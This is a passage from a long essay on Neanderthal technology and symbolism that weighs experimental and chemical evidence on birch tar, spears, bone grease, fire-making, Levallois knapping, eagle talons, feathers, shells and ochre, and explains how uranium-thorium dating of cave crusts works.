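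The raised structure was the most elaborate method and the easiest to manage once the fire was lit. It needs more parts and more firewood, but then the maker only has to keep the fire going. Its yields still varied more than those of the other two methods. With the ash mound, the maker has to keep adjusting, because too much ash cools the bark and too many embers burn the tar. The team member with the most practice got the most consistent results.

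Some reasonable-sounding recipes produced no tar. In one, the team lit one end of a roll and stood it burning end down over a pebble in a pit.

Kozowyk and colleagues also suggested how Neanderthals could have discovered tar without a great leap of imagination. A tight roll of bark left in a fire sometimes has a little tar along its burnt edge. Covering the next roll with ash would produce more, a pit would stop some of it burning away, and a cup would catch the drips. The maker would see a better result at each step, but someone still had to notice that the tar was sticky and think of a use for it.

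### Tar from a stone beside the fire

Two years later Patrick Schmidt, Matthias Blessing and colleagues found an even simpler method. In *Birch tar production does not prove Neanderthal behavioral complexity* (2019), they burned bark in the open air close to river cobbles and scraped off the tar that had condensed on the stone. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the burning took about three hours, and the product resembled Neanderthal tar and worked as glue.

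Condensation is visible as it happens, and it could happen by accident, since birch bark is good tinder and hearths often have stones around them. Schmidt's team concluded that tar alone is no longer evidence of modern thinking or of knowledge passed from person to person. Team member Claudio Tennie suggested in a University of Tübingen press release that Neanderthals may have rediscovered how to make tar several times.

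The North Sea find became the main counterexample. *Middle Paleolithic complex technology and a Neandertal tar-backed tool* (Niekus, Kozowyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a plain flint flake with tar covering about a third of it. Someone had folded the tar over the blunt edge, perhaps as a simple handle. A collector picked up the flake in 2016 on an artificial beach near The Hague, made of sand dredged from the seabed 9 to 13 kilometres offshore. Radiocarbon dating of the tar gave an age of about 50,000 years, close to the limit of the method, and the same deposits have yielded Middle Palaeolithic tools and a piece of Neanderthal skull.

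Niekus's team argued that the maker probably used something like the raised structure, partly because the simpler methods require so many more resources. The table compares the methods for making the North Sea lump, which has a volume of about 2 cubic centimetres and would weigh about 2.3 grams at the usual density of wood tar. The bark figures are calculated from the two teams' best results.

| Method | Most tar from one attempt | Best yield per 100 g of bark | Bark needed for the North Sea lump |
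|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 0.7 g | 0.24 g | 950 g |
| Ash mound | 1.0 g | 1.0 g | 230 g |
| Pit roll | 1.8 g | 2.4 g | 95 g |
| Raised structure | 15.7 g | 9.6 g | 24 g |

Making the lump by condensation would have taken about 10 hours and used about 40 times as much bark as making it with the raised structure. This is a good reason to prefer a better method if one knows it, particularly in a cold landscape with few birches. But anyone could have gathered a kilogram of bark and spent a day by the fire, so these requirements do not rule condensation out.

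The argument from effort is even weaker for Königsaue. Kozowyk's team estimated from the outer dimensions of the two lumps that they originally weighed 5.7 and 1.7 grams. Later scans measured volumes of only 1.1 and 0.7 cubic centimetres, or about 1.3 and 0.8 grams of fresh tar. Unless the lumps have shrunk a great deal, one or two attempts with an ash mound would have produced enough tar for either.

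Niekus and colleagues had two other arguments. The chemistry of the North Sea tar suggested that it formed at 350 to 400°C, while the bark in their best ash mound reached only about 260°C. The tar also contained fine, evenly mixed mineral grains and little charcoal, like tar from the more complex methods. The temperature is a fair argument against the ash mound but not much of one against condensation from burning bark. The grains could have entered later, when someone softened the tar by the fire to reuse it.

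Niekus's team thought that putting so much effort into such an ordinary flake showed how routine tar-making was. But the plain flake could also mean that tar was easy to make, since one might expect to find tar that was hard to make on a better tool.

Newer experiments have found more ways to make small amounts of tar. Podrezov (2026), writing for the Russian science site N + 1, describes how June Versluis and Patrick Schmidt condensed tar from birch leaves that had dried for two weeks. A hundred grams of leaves gave only about 0.04 grams of tar, while the same weight of bark gave 0.11 grams. But leaves produced tar faster, yielding 0.16 grams in 25 minutes against 0.12 grams from bark. The North Sea lump would have taken almost 6 kilograms of leaves, and there is no evidence that Neanderthals used them.

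A tar maker could also speed up production by running several fires at once. *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes exponentially increases behavioural complexity* (2023) modelled condensation as a network of steps and found that running three fires together made the process much more complicated than running one. Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, objected that tar can form by accident, so researchers first have to show which method Neanderthals used. They are right that this should come first, because a model of a method is evidence about Neanderthals only if they used that method.

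### The chemistry of the Königsaue pieces

Schmidt had already tried to identify how Neanderthals made the tar found at Königsaue. Schmidt, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, made 61 samples of tar, 31 with two aboveground methods and 30 with three underground ones. They used infrared light to compare these samples with the ancient pieces. Each kind of chemical bond absorbs particular wavelengths, so the wavelengths a sample absorbs roughly indicate its composition.

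The main difference was in suberin, a large molecule that helps make bark waterproof. Condensation leaves most of the suberin behind because the tar rises as vapour, while tar made underground drips down as a liquid and carries some suberin with it. The infrared signal that the team attributed to suberin was clearly stronger in all the underground samples, and both Königsaue pieces had it. The ancient pieces also lacked certain molecules found in soot that were present in a condensation sample but not in one from a raised structure.

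Schmidt's team concluded that Neanderthals had made the Königsaue tar underground, although Schmidt had argued four years earlier that tar proved nothing about Neanderthal minds.

The main challenge then came from a researcher who thinks highly of Neanderthal technology. For *Suberin-related bands identified with FTIR are unreliable to differentiate Neanderthal tar production* (2025), Kozowyk, Langejans and Poulis made 87 more tar samples. On average, the underground tars again differed from the condensation tars. But more than ten of the 48 condensation tars had a suberin signal at least as strong as that of some pit-roll tars, and in 15 of the 39 underground tars, another pair of signals looked more like those of aboveground tar.

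Reheating can also reverse the relative strength of that second pair, so a condensation tar that someone had warmed and reused might look as if it had been made underground. The Königsaue pieces had also lain among peat and lake mud for tens of thousands of years. Peat contains suberin from roots, and Schmidt's team found other substances in the pieces that probably came from the soil. Nobody has tested whether suberin from peat can get into buried tar.

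A rough calculation shows how much weaker the evidence has become. If nearly all underground tars have a strong suberin signal, and about one in five condensation tars does too, then finding the signal in an ancient piece multiplies the odds of an underground method by about five. That would be useful evidence but far from proof, and the second piece adds little if both took up suberin from the same peat. The absence of soot molecules also suggests an underground method, but the comparison used only one modern sample of each kind, and these molecules may not last 50,000 years. An underground method at Königsaue is still more likely than not, but it is no longer established. *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques* (2023) describes similar difficulties with other chemical markers.

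The excavators of a hearth in Vanguard Cave, Gibraltar, think Neanderthals used it to make tar from rockrose, a resinous shrub. Podrezov dates the hearth to between 72,900 and 49,800 years ago. If the excavators are right, archaeologists can infer how Neanderthals made tar from the hearth as well as from the tar itself.

### Planning and teaching

An underground method would have required a fair amount of planning. The maker has to collect bark, sticks and firewood, assemble them in the right order and tend a fire for hours before seeing any glue. Like setting a snare, this would have taxed working memory, at least for the people who developed the method and had no routine to follow.

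Schmidt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about teaching. The maker cannot see what happens underground or correct it halfway through, so learners would have had to copy a recipe precisely. They also think that Neanderthals must have improved on a simpler method and passed the improvement on, which is called cumulative culture, because nobody would have invented this one from nothing.

The first part of this argument is too strong, because a hidden process does not by itself require exact copying, let alone language. People who bake roots in hot ash cannot see them cooking, but they can dig one up, taste it and leave the next one in for longer. A tar-maker can likewise open the mound, see how much tar there is and change something next time. Learning from others would still have prevented many failed attempts, and it is the most likely way for the craft to have survived.

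If Neanderthals made tar only by condensation, their tar is weaker evidence of cognitive ability. They would still have had to notice a useful by-product, remember how it formed and combine it with a stone tool, but hardly anyone now doubts that they could do this.

The record holds only five pieces of tar, too few to show whether the craft improved. Niekus and colleagues see the same way of making and using tar over 150,000 years, and infer that small, mobile groups maintained a complex craft. But people could have produced the same pieces by repeatedly rediscovering the technique, as Tennie proposes. So little visible change also fits Wynn's view that Neanderthals seldom set out to improve their inventions.

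The evidence from tar doesn't show that modern humans had an advantage. Schmidt and colleagues know of no chemically identified birch tar from any Palaeolithic site of modern humans, and the oldest African glue they cite is more than 100,000 years younger than the Neanderthal tar from Campitello. This doesn't show that Neanderthals were cleverer, because Africa had no birches. People there used resin and tar from *Podocarpus*, a conifer, and sometimes mixed resin with ochre or quartz. Archaeologists who take those glues as evidence of inventiveness should take Neanderthal tar as evidence of it too.

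Neanderthals may also have made tar to treat wounds. Bierenstiel and colleagues (2026), in *Antibacterial properties of experimentally produced birch tar and its medicinal affordances*, found that birch tar moderately slows the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds, whichever way they made it. Mi'kmaq people in eastern Canada have used birch tar as a wound dressing. A wound needs much less tar than a handle does, so even the least productive method could have been worthwhile.

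### String and wood

*Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications* (Bruce Hardy and colleagues, 2020) describes a scrap of cord about 6 millimetres long, stuck to the underside of a stone flake. The flake came from a layer between 52,000 and 41,000 years old at Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in south-eastern France. The maker had twisted three bundles of fibre, probably from the inner bark of a conifer, in one direction and then twisted them together in the other. The opposing twists keep the cord from unravelling.

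Hardy's team argued that making such cord requires keeping track of several operations at once and implies an understanding of pairs, sets and numbers. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far, since people can learn to plait by feel without counting. The cord matters more because people with string can make bags, nets and nooses, so Neanderthals had the material for snares, whether or not they set any. The cord is recent enough that Neanderthals could have learned the craft from modern humans, who had already reached the Rhône valley.

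Much larger wooden objects survived in an opencast mine at Schöningen in Germany, where Hartmut Thieme began finding spears in the 1990s among the bones of butchered horses. There are at least ten, mostly of spruce and around 2 metres long. The makers chose slow-growing trees with dense wood and cut the points from the hard base of the trunk, to one side of the soft core. When Annemieke Milks and colleagues (2019) gave replicas to trained javelin throwers, the athletes could hit a target 20 metres away. The bows that modern humans may have had at Mandrin in France would have had a much longer range.

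Thieme thought the spears were about 400,000 years old, and later estimates put them at about 300,000. Jarod Hutson and colleagues dated snail fossils from the site by measuring the slow chemical change of amino acids trapped inside them, and estimated that the spears were about 200,000 years old (*Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior around 200,000 years ago*, 2025). If they are right, the hunters were almost certainly Neanderthals and not an earlier kind of human. The archaeologist Thomas Terberger told the Associated Press that the arguments were interesting but had not fully convinced him.

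Whichever date is right, the spears show that people could choose suitable wood, spend hours shaping it with stone tools and hunt large, fast animals, probably in groups. This counts against Mithen's theory that the mind kept knowledge of animals separate from toolmaking, but not against Tattersall's theory, because making and using spears does not require symbolic thought.

Archaeologists have recorded nearly 600 wooden objects or their imprints at Abric Romaní in Spain, where floods and minerals in the water preserved wood (Hashemi, 2026, *An Unprecedented Trove of Ancient Wooden Tools Uncovered at a Rock Shelter*). People had clearly shaped 13 of them, and some may have been weapons, trays or plates.

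### Fat and fire

Hunters who live mostly on lean meat can fall ill, because the body can use only a limited amount of protein for energy. They also need fat or carbohydrate, but in winter and early spring their prey may be thin, with much of its remaining fat inside the bones. People can easily reach the marrow by cracking a long bone, but to extract the grease from spongy bone they have to smash the bone into small pieces, heat these in water and skim off the fat.

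*Large-scale processing of within-bone nutrients by Neanderthals, 125,000 years ago* (Lutz Kindler and colleagues, 2025) argues that Neanderthals extracted nutrients from animal bones at Neumark-Nord, beside a lake in eastern Germany. The team found the bones of at least 172 large animals, mostly horses, deer and cattle, smashed into many thousands of pieces in a small area with signs of fire. Until this find, the earliest good evidence for the practice came from the Upper Palaeolithic.

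No container survives, so the boiling is inferred from the broken bones. Experiments show that water can be heated over a fire in a hide or bark vessel without the vessel burning. Rendering only a few bones is hardly worth the trouble, which suggests that Neanderthals collected and perhaps stored them until they had enough. If so, they planned over days or longer and did unpleasant work for food they would eat later. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that Neanderthals lived from one hunt to the next.

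Making tar or bone grease requires fire, and some archaeologists have doubted that Neanderthals could start one. In 2011, Dennis Sandgathe and colleagues pointed out that traces of fire at two French caves were rarest in cold periods, when people would have needed fire most. They suggested that Neanderthals collected fire from lightning strikes and went without it when there were none.

*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Rob Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports much older signs of fire-making from Barnham in eastern England. About 400,000 years ago, people repeatedly burned fires on the same patch of clay. Flint hand axes cracked by heat lay nearby, along with two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is very rare in the area, so the team thinks people brought it there to light fires.

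There are no human bones at Barnham. Davis's team thinks early Neanderthals made the fires, because a skull of about the same age from Swanscombe in Kent has Neanderthal features. That is plausible, but the attribution depends on a different site, and two pieces of pyrite are limited evidence. If the team is right, the Neanderthal line knew how to make fire long before it met modern humans. Individual groups could still have lost the skill or had too little fuel, which would explain the evidence from the French caves.

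### Levallois knapping step by step

Stone tools are far more common than any of these finds, and the Levallois technique is the most demanding that Neanderthals used regularly. A knapper who wants one large flake of a particular shape works roughly as follows:

1. The knapper chooses a lump of flint without cracks and strikes flakes off all round its edge. This divides the stone into a deep lower side and a flatter upper face.
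2. Using the edge as a place to strike, the knapper removes flakes from the upper face towards the middle, until it is gently domed like the shell of a tortoise. A crack tends to follow the surface above it, so the dome controls the shape of the final flake. If the face is too flat, the flake may break off short.
3. At one end, the knapper chips away tiny flakes to make a small, firm platform at the right angle.
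4. A single hard blow just behind the edge of the platform splits off the top of the dome. The result is a broad flake with a sharp edge almost all the way round.
5. The blow leaves the face flatter than before, so the knapper has to restore the dome before striking another flake of the same kind.

Most of the blows in Levallois knapping only prepare the stone for a later one, and a mistake at any stage can spoil the core. Metin Eren and Stephen Lycett (2012), in *Why Levallois?*, made and measured Levallois flakes and found that they were more even in thickness than the waste flakes from preparing the core. An even flake is easier to resharpen, so Neanderthals had a practical reason to do the extra work.

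Levallois knapping is difficult to learn, but learning it may not require language. In 1997, Katsuhiko Ohnuma and colleagues taught it to two groups of Japanese students, one with spoken explanations and the other only by demonstration. The two groups did about equally well. The silent teachers still deliberately demonstrated each step, so the experiment doesn't show that people could learn the technique without a teacher. Early modern humans also used Levallois knapping, so it is evidence of an ability they shared with Neanderthals.

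### Blades and flakes

Upper Palaeolithic toolkits look different mainly because they contain many blades, flakes at least twice as long as they are wide. Knappers struck them one after another from a prism-shaped core. Archaeologists long assumed that blades gave more cutting edge from the same amount of stone, and that this helped modern humans outcompete Neanderthals.

Eren, Aaron Greenspan and Garth Sampson (2008) tested the assumption in *Are Upper Paleolithic blade cores more productive than Middle Paleolithic discoidal cores?* They made blades, and they made flakes by another common Neanderthal method, striking a disc-shaped core from around its edge towards the centre. They compared how many usable pieces each method produced, how much stone it wasted, how much cutting edge it gave and how long the tools lasted.

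Overall, neither method was significantly more efficient, and flakes did better in some respects. A broad flake has more stone behind its edge than a narrow blade, so its user can resharpen it more times before it is too small to hold. Neanderthals who kept making flakes were therefore not missing an obvious improvement.

Eren's team suggested that modern humans may have valued blades partly as a shared style that helped hold scattered groups together. Blades may also have made weapons easier to repair, because a hunter could replace a broken one with another of similar width that fit the same slot in the wooden or bone handle. The experiment measured the stone pieces on their own and did not test how well they worked as replaceable parts.

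## Eagle talons, feathers, shells and pigments

People wear ornaments mainly for others to see, whereas tar and spears would be useful even to someone living alone. Archaeologists looking for symbolic behaviour among Neanderthals have therefore concentrated on things they might have worn and minerals they might have painted with. The oldest strong candidate is a group of eight eagle talons from Krapina, a rock shelter in Croatia. The talons are about 130,000 years old, so their owners are very unlikely to have copied the idea from modern humans, who settled in Europe much later.

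### Eight talons from Krapina

Dragutin Gorjanović-Kramberger excavated Krapina between 1899 and 1905 and listed the claws among his finds, but for a century nobody recognised the marks on them. Radovčić, Oros Sršen and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Neandertal Jewelry*, examined them under a microscope. All eight come from white-tailed eagles, which have a wingspan of about two metres, and they belonged to at least three birds. A toe bone from the same level fits one of the talons. The team described four kinds of marks:

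- Four of the talons have cut marks, mostly close to the joint, and the toe bone has at least 21. Someone cutting through the tendons to free a claw would leave marks in these places.
- The edges of most of these cuts are smooth, while cuts on many other bones from the site are sharp. The team thinks string or sinew wore the edges down.
- All eight talons have small polished or rubbed patches. An eagle's claws do not touch one another in life, so the team attributes the patches to talons knocking together on a string.
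- The three largest talons have tiny nicks in the edge about a centimetre from the joint, where a cord might have sat. The team admits that natural damage could have caused these.

The cut marks are the strongest evidence. An eagle's foot has hardly any meat, and if the birds had died in the shelter, their wings and skulls should have been found too, so someone probably wanted the claws.

It is less certain that anyone strung the talons together. None has a drilled hole, although a cord tied round the thick base would hold a talon. Radovčić and colleagues did no experiments with talons. They relied on a test with shell beads, in which strung shells developed similar wear only if they touched one another and the string was soaked in diluted vinegar and ochre. A living eagle's claw also has a horny sheath over the bone, so the bony tips could have rubbed together only after the sheaths came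 off.

Five years later, in *Surface analysis of an eagle talon from Krapina*, the team (Radovčić, Birarda and colleagues 2020) reported a tiny fibre inside a cut mark on one of the talons, as well as specks of colour. A thin natural layer of silicate covered them, which suggests that they are ancient. Infrared analysis showed that the fibre was animal protein, most likely collagen, and that the specks were charcoal and red and yellow ochre (earth or rock coloured by iron oxides). Nobody has found ochre elsewhere at Krapina.

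The fibre could be the remains of a leather or sinew cord. But tendon is also made of collagen, and a shred of it could easily have stuck in a cut made to sever the tendon. The team thinks this unlikely because the wear suggests the claw had been off the foot for some time. The charcoal may have come from a hearth in the same level. The infrared signals were noisy, and the team has tested only this one talon, so the evidence for ochre is suggestive but needs confirming on the other seven.

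The best explanation for the Krapina talons is still that they were an ornament, because no other single use accounts for the cuts, the smoothing and the polish. If they were an ornament, that counts against Mithen's theory of separate mental compartments. It would not refute Tattersall's view, because an ornament need not be a symbol, as Botha argued about the Blombos shells.

### Telling an ornament from leftovers

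Analysts first have to establish that people made the marks. Animals trampling a bone in sandy soil leave many fine, shallow scratches, while a stone edge tends to leave straight grooves with a V-shaped cross-section, often several side by side. *Provenance, modification and use of manganese-rich rocks at Le Moustier* notes that several supposed Neanderthal engravings and ornaments turned out to be natural.

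The position of a cut helps show its purpose. Cuts where large muscles attach suggest that people ate the animal, and cuts at the base of a claw suggest that someone wanted the claw. But a claw can serve as a hook or piercing tool as well as an ornament, so analysts also look for signs of how it was used, such as a hole, colouring, or wear where a cord would have rubbed.

Most Neanderthal claws fail this last test. A table in Majkić, Evans and colleagues (2017), *A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea*, includes 11 sites with signs that someone cut off a bird's claws, usually on only one or two bones per layer. Romandini, Peresani and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent Evidence of Eagle Talons Used by Late Neanderthals in Europe*, describe two golden eagle toe bones from these sites, both about 50,000 years old, one from Rio Secco in Italy and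 the other from Mandrin in France. The cuts on the Mandrin bone are still sharp. Radovčić and colleagues suggest that a claw worn alone would have had nothing to rub against. This is reasonable, but it means that a lack of wear never counts as evidence against an ornament, even though wear is treated as evidence for one.

Rodríguez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2019), in *The Châtelperronian Neanderthals of Cova Foradada (Calafell, Spain) used imperial eagle phalanges*, interpret an imperial eagle's toe bone from this cave in north-eastern Spain as the oldest evidence in Iberia of people using eagle claws symbolically. They think the custom may have survived from the Middle Palaeolithic into the period when modern humans were arriving.

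However clear the cut marks are, it is uncertain who made them. Attributing them to Neanderthals depends first on the stone tools in the same layer, which include eight blades or blade fragments with one edge deliberately blunted into a curve. *The Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition occupations from Cova Foradada* classifies these tools as Châtelperronian, although the site lies well south of the others with this toolkit. The attribution also assumes that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, which is disputed. The same dispute affects the pendants from the Grotte du Renne. If modern humans made the tools, they probably cut off the claw as well. Krapina is much stronger evidence because only Neanderthals are known from there.

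### Wings without much meat

Feathers rot, so the evidence for their use as ornaments comes from wing bones. In *Birds of a Feather*, Finlayson, Brown and colleagues (2012) used a catalogue of 1,699 fossil bird sites across Europe, North Africa and northern Asia to study 18 species of birds of prey and crows that scavenge or nest on cliffs. Six or more of these species occurred at about 19 percent of Middle Palaeolithic sites, 10 percent of Upper Palaeolithic sites and 3 percent of sites with no sign of people. Birds with dark wing feathers were especially common where people had lived.

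However, cliff-nesting birds and people both use caves, so their remains can end up in the same deposits even if people never handled the birds. The team therefore examined 604 bird bones from three Gibraltar caves for direct evidence of human handling and found cuts from stone tools on 33 of them. Wing bones made up 56 percent of the collection and had cuts more often than other bones. Since a bird's meat is mostly on its breast, the team concluded that Neanderthals wanted the large flight feathers.

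This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, wing bones are often over-represented in old deposits for reasons that have nothing to do with people. The team found no sign that denser bones had survived better, but it could test this only for the red-billed chough in one cave. Second, Neanderthals may have butchered many of these birds for food. Of the 33 cut bones, 24 come from red-billed and Alpine choughs, relatives of the crow that are small enough to cook whole, and only nine come from eagles, vultures and kites. Burning, a human tooth mark and cuts on leg bones show that Neanderthals did eat some birds. Finlayson and colleagues reply that hardly any recent people are known to eat crows or birds of prey.

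The team also rules out bedding because feathers decay quickly in soil, but bedding only has to last a few nights. Ornament is therefore a plausible use for the feathers, but not the only one. The layers date from about 57,000 to 28,000 years ago. Higham and colleagues think the Mousterian had ended everywhere in Europe well before the youngest layers formed, so the older layers are safer evidence.

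### Seven notches on a raven's wing

Majkić's team argues that claws and feathers are only circumstantial evidence of ornaments, because no one has found the finished ornaments. The team offers more direct evidence from the Zaskalnaya VI rock shelter in Crimea, an 18-millimetre piece of raven wing bone with seven notches along one centimetre of it. The bone came from a layer that is between 43,000 and 38,000 years old and also contained Neanderthal bones. The site has no Upper Palaeolithic layers.

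Under the microscope, the notches fall into two sets. The maker sawed five deep notches straight across the bone, probably with the same flake. The second and sixth notches are shallower and slanted, and look like single strokes. The team thinks the maker cut the five first, then noticed two wide gaps and added the other two to fill them.

To test whether the even spacing was intended, Majkić and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap. Perfectly even spacing would give a value of zero. The raven bone's value is 20.5 percent, so its gaps typically differ from their average of roughly 1.7 millimetres by about a third of a millimetre. Without the two added notches, the value would be 30.7 percent.

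Nine volunteers then used flint flakes to cut seven evenly spaced notches into the same length of turkey bone, twice each. Their scores averaged 22.3 percent the first time and 20.6 percent the second. The team also measured 36 rows of notches on Upper Palaeolithic bones. Most rows that looked regular scored between 10 and 25 percent, and most that looked irregular scored between 30 and 55 percent. By this standard, the two extra notches made an uneven row even.

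| Row of notches | Variation in spacing |
|---|---|
| Raven bone, first five notches | 30.7% |
| Raven bone, all seven | 20.5% |
| Volunteers, seven notches, first attempt | 22.3% (average) |
| Volunteers, seven notches, second attempt | 20.6% (average) |
| Volunteers, fourteen notches with more room | 16.7% (average) |

Some of this could be chance. The score of 30.7 percent implies that the two wide gaps were not quite twice as wide as the two narrow ones. Two stray cuts landing anywhere along the row would have about a one in five chance of falling one in each wide gap, and a smaller chance of both landing near the middle. By this rough calculation, an accident is unlikely, but not extremely so. The direction of the cuts under the microscope is another reason to doubt an accident, because slips of the tool usually run parallel to the notch beside them and these do not.

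The experiment lacked a useful comparison group of volunteers asked to notch a bone simply to make it easier to grip. All the volunteers whose spacing the team scored were trying to cut evenly, but people roughening a handle might also space their cuts fairly evenly, without caring how it looked. The team answers that the two shallow notches would have added almost nothing to the grip.

The maker probably wanted the row to look regular. This suggests an eye for pattern and a steady hand, but the row could be decoration, a tally or just neat work. Modern humans were already in Europe by that date, so they could have influenced the maker, although the radiocarbon dates for these Crimean sites may be thousands of years too young.

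### Shells from the Spanish coast

The closest thing to Neanderthal beads comes from Cueva de los Aviones, a sea cave in south-eastern Spain. João Zilhão and colleagues reported in 2010 that it contained cockle-like shells with holes near the hinge, some with traces of red pigment. *An Ochered Fossil Marine Shell From the Mousterian of Fumane Cave, Italy* describes the holes as natural. Waves and predators often pierce shells, so anyone can collect ones from a beach that are ready to string. Choosing pierced shells would still be deliberate, but natural holes are not evidence of craft. Only wear from a cord would show that somebody had worn the shells.

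A thorny oyster shell from the cave had ochre on its inner side, and Zilhão's team thought it had served as a paint container. *Middle Stone Age Ochre Processing and Behavioural Complexity* reports the objection that this half of the shell is too shallow to hold much. The cave also yielded a horse's foot bone with orange colouring at one end, which may have been used to mix or apply pigment.

Radiocarbon dating put the shells at about 50,000 years old, close to the limit of the method. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann, Zilhão and colleagues dated a mineral crust that had formed over the deposit to between 115,000 and 120,000 years ago. If the crust does lie above the shells, they are at least that old. Even the younger date is probably before modern humans reached Iberia. The older date would make the shells about as old as the earliest widely accepted beads made by modern humans, and would rule out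 Neanderthals having copied them.

Excavators at Fumane Cave in northern Italy found a single fossil shell with ochre on it, at least 45,000 years old. Fossils of this kind do not wash into caves, so someone probably carried it there, but one shell is not enough evidence of a custom.

### Ochre with and without a purpose

Neanderthals or their close relatives used mineral colours much earlier than this. At Maastricht-Belvédère in the Netherlands, excavators found 15 small spots of iron oxide between 250,000 and 200,000 years old. *Ochre Bathing of the Bearded Vulture* reports that they seem to be drops of an ochre-rich liquid, and that the nearest known source of the mineral is 40 kilometres away. Somebody apparently carried the mineral to the site, ground it up and mixed it with liquid, some of which spilled.

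The drops don't show what the liquid was for. Ochre can be used to treat hides and thicken glue, and it may have protected skin or covered smells. Ochre on bone awls and hide-softening tools at the Grotte du Renne suggests leatherwork. Neanderthals also collected black manganese oxides, which make good body paint but also help fires light. Even bearded vultures stain their feathers by bathing in rusty pools, and biologists still debate why.

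Some archaeologists reply that recent peoples who use ochre for practical jobs nearly always give the colour a meaning too, so long-term use by Neanderthals probably became symbolic. But those peoples are all modern humans, and the inference holds only if Neanderthals behaved in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

Pieces of ochre shaped to make lines are better evidence, because nobody needs a point to rub powder into a hide. d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea*, studied 14 pieces from Crimea and two from mainland Ukraine. They think that practical jobs could explain most of these, but not three from the Zaskalnaya V rock shelter:

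- A yellow piece 4.5 centimetres long has the shape of a crayon. Its maker scraped it roughly into form, ground it smooth, and later sharpened the tip again by chipping and regrinding it.
- A dark red fragment seems to be the lower end of a similar crayon. After it broke, someone cut a deep groove into it, probably to get powder.
- A flat orange piece has a row of curved, nearly parallel lines, all cut in the same direction with the same tool. The ridges between them are smooth, as if people had handled or carried it for some time.

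A crayon shape alone is weak evidence that someone shaped a piece of ochre deliberately. When the archaeologist Lyn Wadley ground lumps of ochre to make powder, some ended up pointed by accident. These pieces had the same wear on their tips as on their sides and showed no signs of resharpening. D'Errico and colleagues argue that the yellow crayon is different because its maker reworked the tip several times using different techniques.

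Resharpening is good evidence that someone used the crayon for marking, but weaker evidence that the marks were symbols, since a leatherworker might draw a line to show where to cut. Live Science's *Crimean Stone Age 'crayons' were used by Neanderthals for symbolic drawings* notes that the team found no drawings. The yellow crayon comes from a trench without a recorded layer, so its age is less certain than that of the other two. Because the team chose the 16 pieces partly for their signs of working, the proportion of crayons among them, three out of 16, can't show how common crayons were among the 291 pieces of ochre and stained objects reported from Crimea.

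### Why so few?

Sceptics can accept several of these finds and still see a large difference in behaviour. *Presumed Symbolic Use of Diurnal Raptors by Neanderthals* notes that modern humans in Israel, north-western Africa and South Africa made shell beads between about 100,000 and 70,000 years ago, mostly from one type of small sea snail. By about 34,000 years ago, people at Sungir in Russia were making thousands of ivory beads. Neanderthals left a group of talons at one site, a few shells at another and a notched bone at a third. Even *The earliest unambiguous Neanderthal engravings on cave walls* accepts that Neanderthal symbolic products are few.

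How similar the beads are matters more than how many there are. If many people chose the same kind of shell and pierced it the same way, they were probably following a convention, while a single talon could reflect one person's choice.

One reply is that most Neanderthal ornaments have rotted, as feathers and paint on skin certainly would. But teeth and shell last, and Neanderthals had plenty of animal teeth they could have pierced. Preservation can explain the missing beads only if Neanderthals preferred perishable ornaments. Finlayson and colleagues hold a similar view, which is hard to test because the best evidence would have rotted.

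Population size is a better reply. If there were a tenth as many Neanderthals as modern humans, and each was just as likely to make an ornament, archaeologists should expect to find a tenth as many Neanderthal ornaments. Straffon and Tennie argue that a lack of contact between groups could make those ornaments less alike, which small numbers alone would not do.

The African ochre record gives this explanation some support. A survey by Rimtautas Dapschauskas and colleagues, summarised by d'Errico and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 pieces from 87 African sites. Ochre use was sporadic until about 160,000 years ago and then became habitual, though even then only about a third of sites had any. So modern humans and their African ancestors also used ochre only occasionally for a very long time, and many of the African pieces show no clearer signs of purpose than those from Europe. Growing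 populations could explain the later increase, whether or not a small gain in ability helped them to grow.

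## Marks and structures in caves

Marks on cave walls stay where they were made, whereas a pendant can be traded, given away or slip down into an older layer. But wall marks are harder to date than portable pigments and ornaments. Radiocarbon dating works on charcoal drawings, but not on red paint made from iron oxide, which contains no carbon, or on engravings, which add no material to the wall. Archaeologists therefore date whatever covers the mark, usually a mineral crust or a bank of sediment. The most disputed claims for Neanderthal art come from three Spanish caves and depend on crust samples that typically weigh less than a hundredth of a gram.

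### How a crust gives a minimum age

Water seeping through limestone carries a little dissolved uranium but hardly any thorium, because thorium barely dissolves. When the water leaves a film of calcium carbonate on a cave wall, the film traps the uranium. One form, uranium-234, slowly decays into thorium-230, so thorium builds up in the film at a known rate. Thorium-230 is also radioactive, and half of it decays about every 75,600 years.

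In the simplest case, the crust started with no thorium and with its two main forms of uranium in balance. Its age in years is then

age = −ln(1 − R) / 0.00000917

where R is the radioactivity of the thorium-230 divided by that of the uranium-234. A ratio of 0.17 means that the crust is about 20,000 years old, and a ratio of 0.45 means about 65,000 years.

A crust that grew over paint must be younger than the paint, so its age is a minimum age for the paint. The stone underneath gives a maximum age. A young crust reveals little about the paint's age, because water may have reached that part of the wall long after someone painted it.

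Two kinds of error can make a crust look too old. Water may bring in dirt that already contains thorium-230. Laboratories correct for this by measuring thorium-232, which does not come from the decay of uranium, but the correction adds uncertainty. Water can also wash uranium out of the crust later and leave the thorium behind, which raises R as aging does. The table uses the formula above to show how much uranium a younger crust would have to lose to look 65,000 years old.

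| True age of the crust | Uranium it would have to lose |
|---|---|
| 40,000 years | 32% |
| 30,000 years | 46% |
| 20,000 years | 63% |
| 12,000 years | 77% |

These illustrative figures assume that the uranium disappeared all at once, shortly before sampling. A slower loss would have to remove more.

### The dates from three Spanish caves

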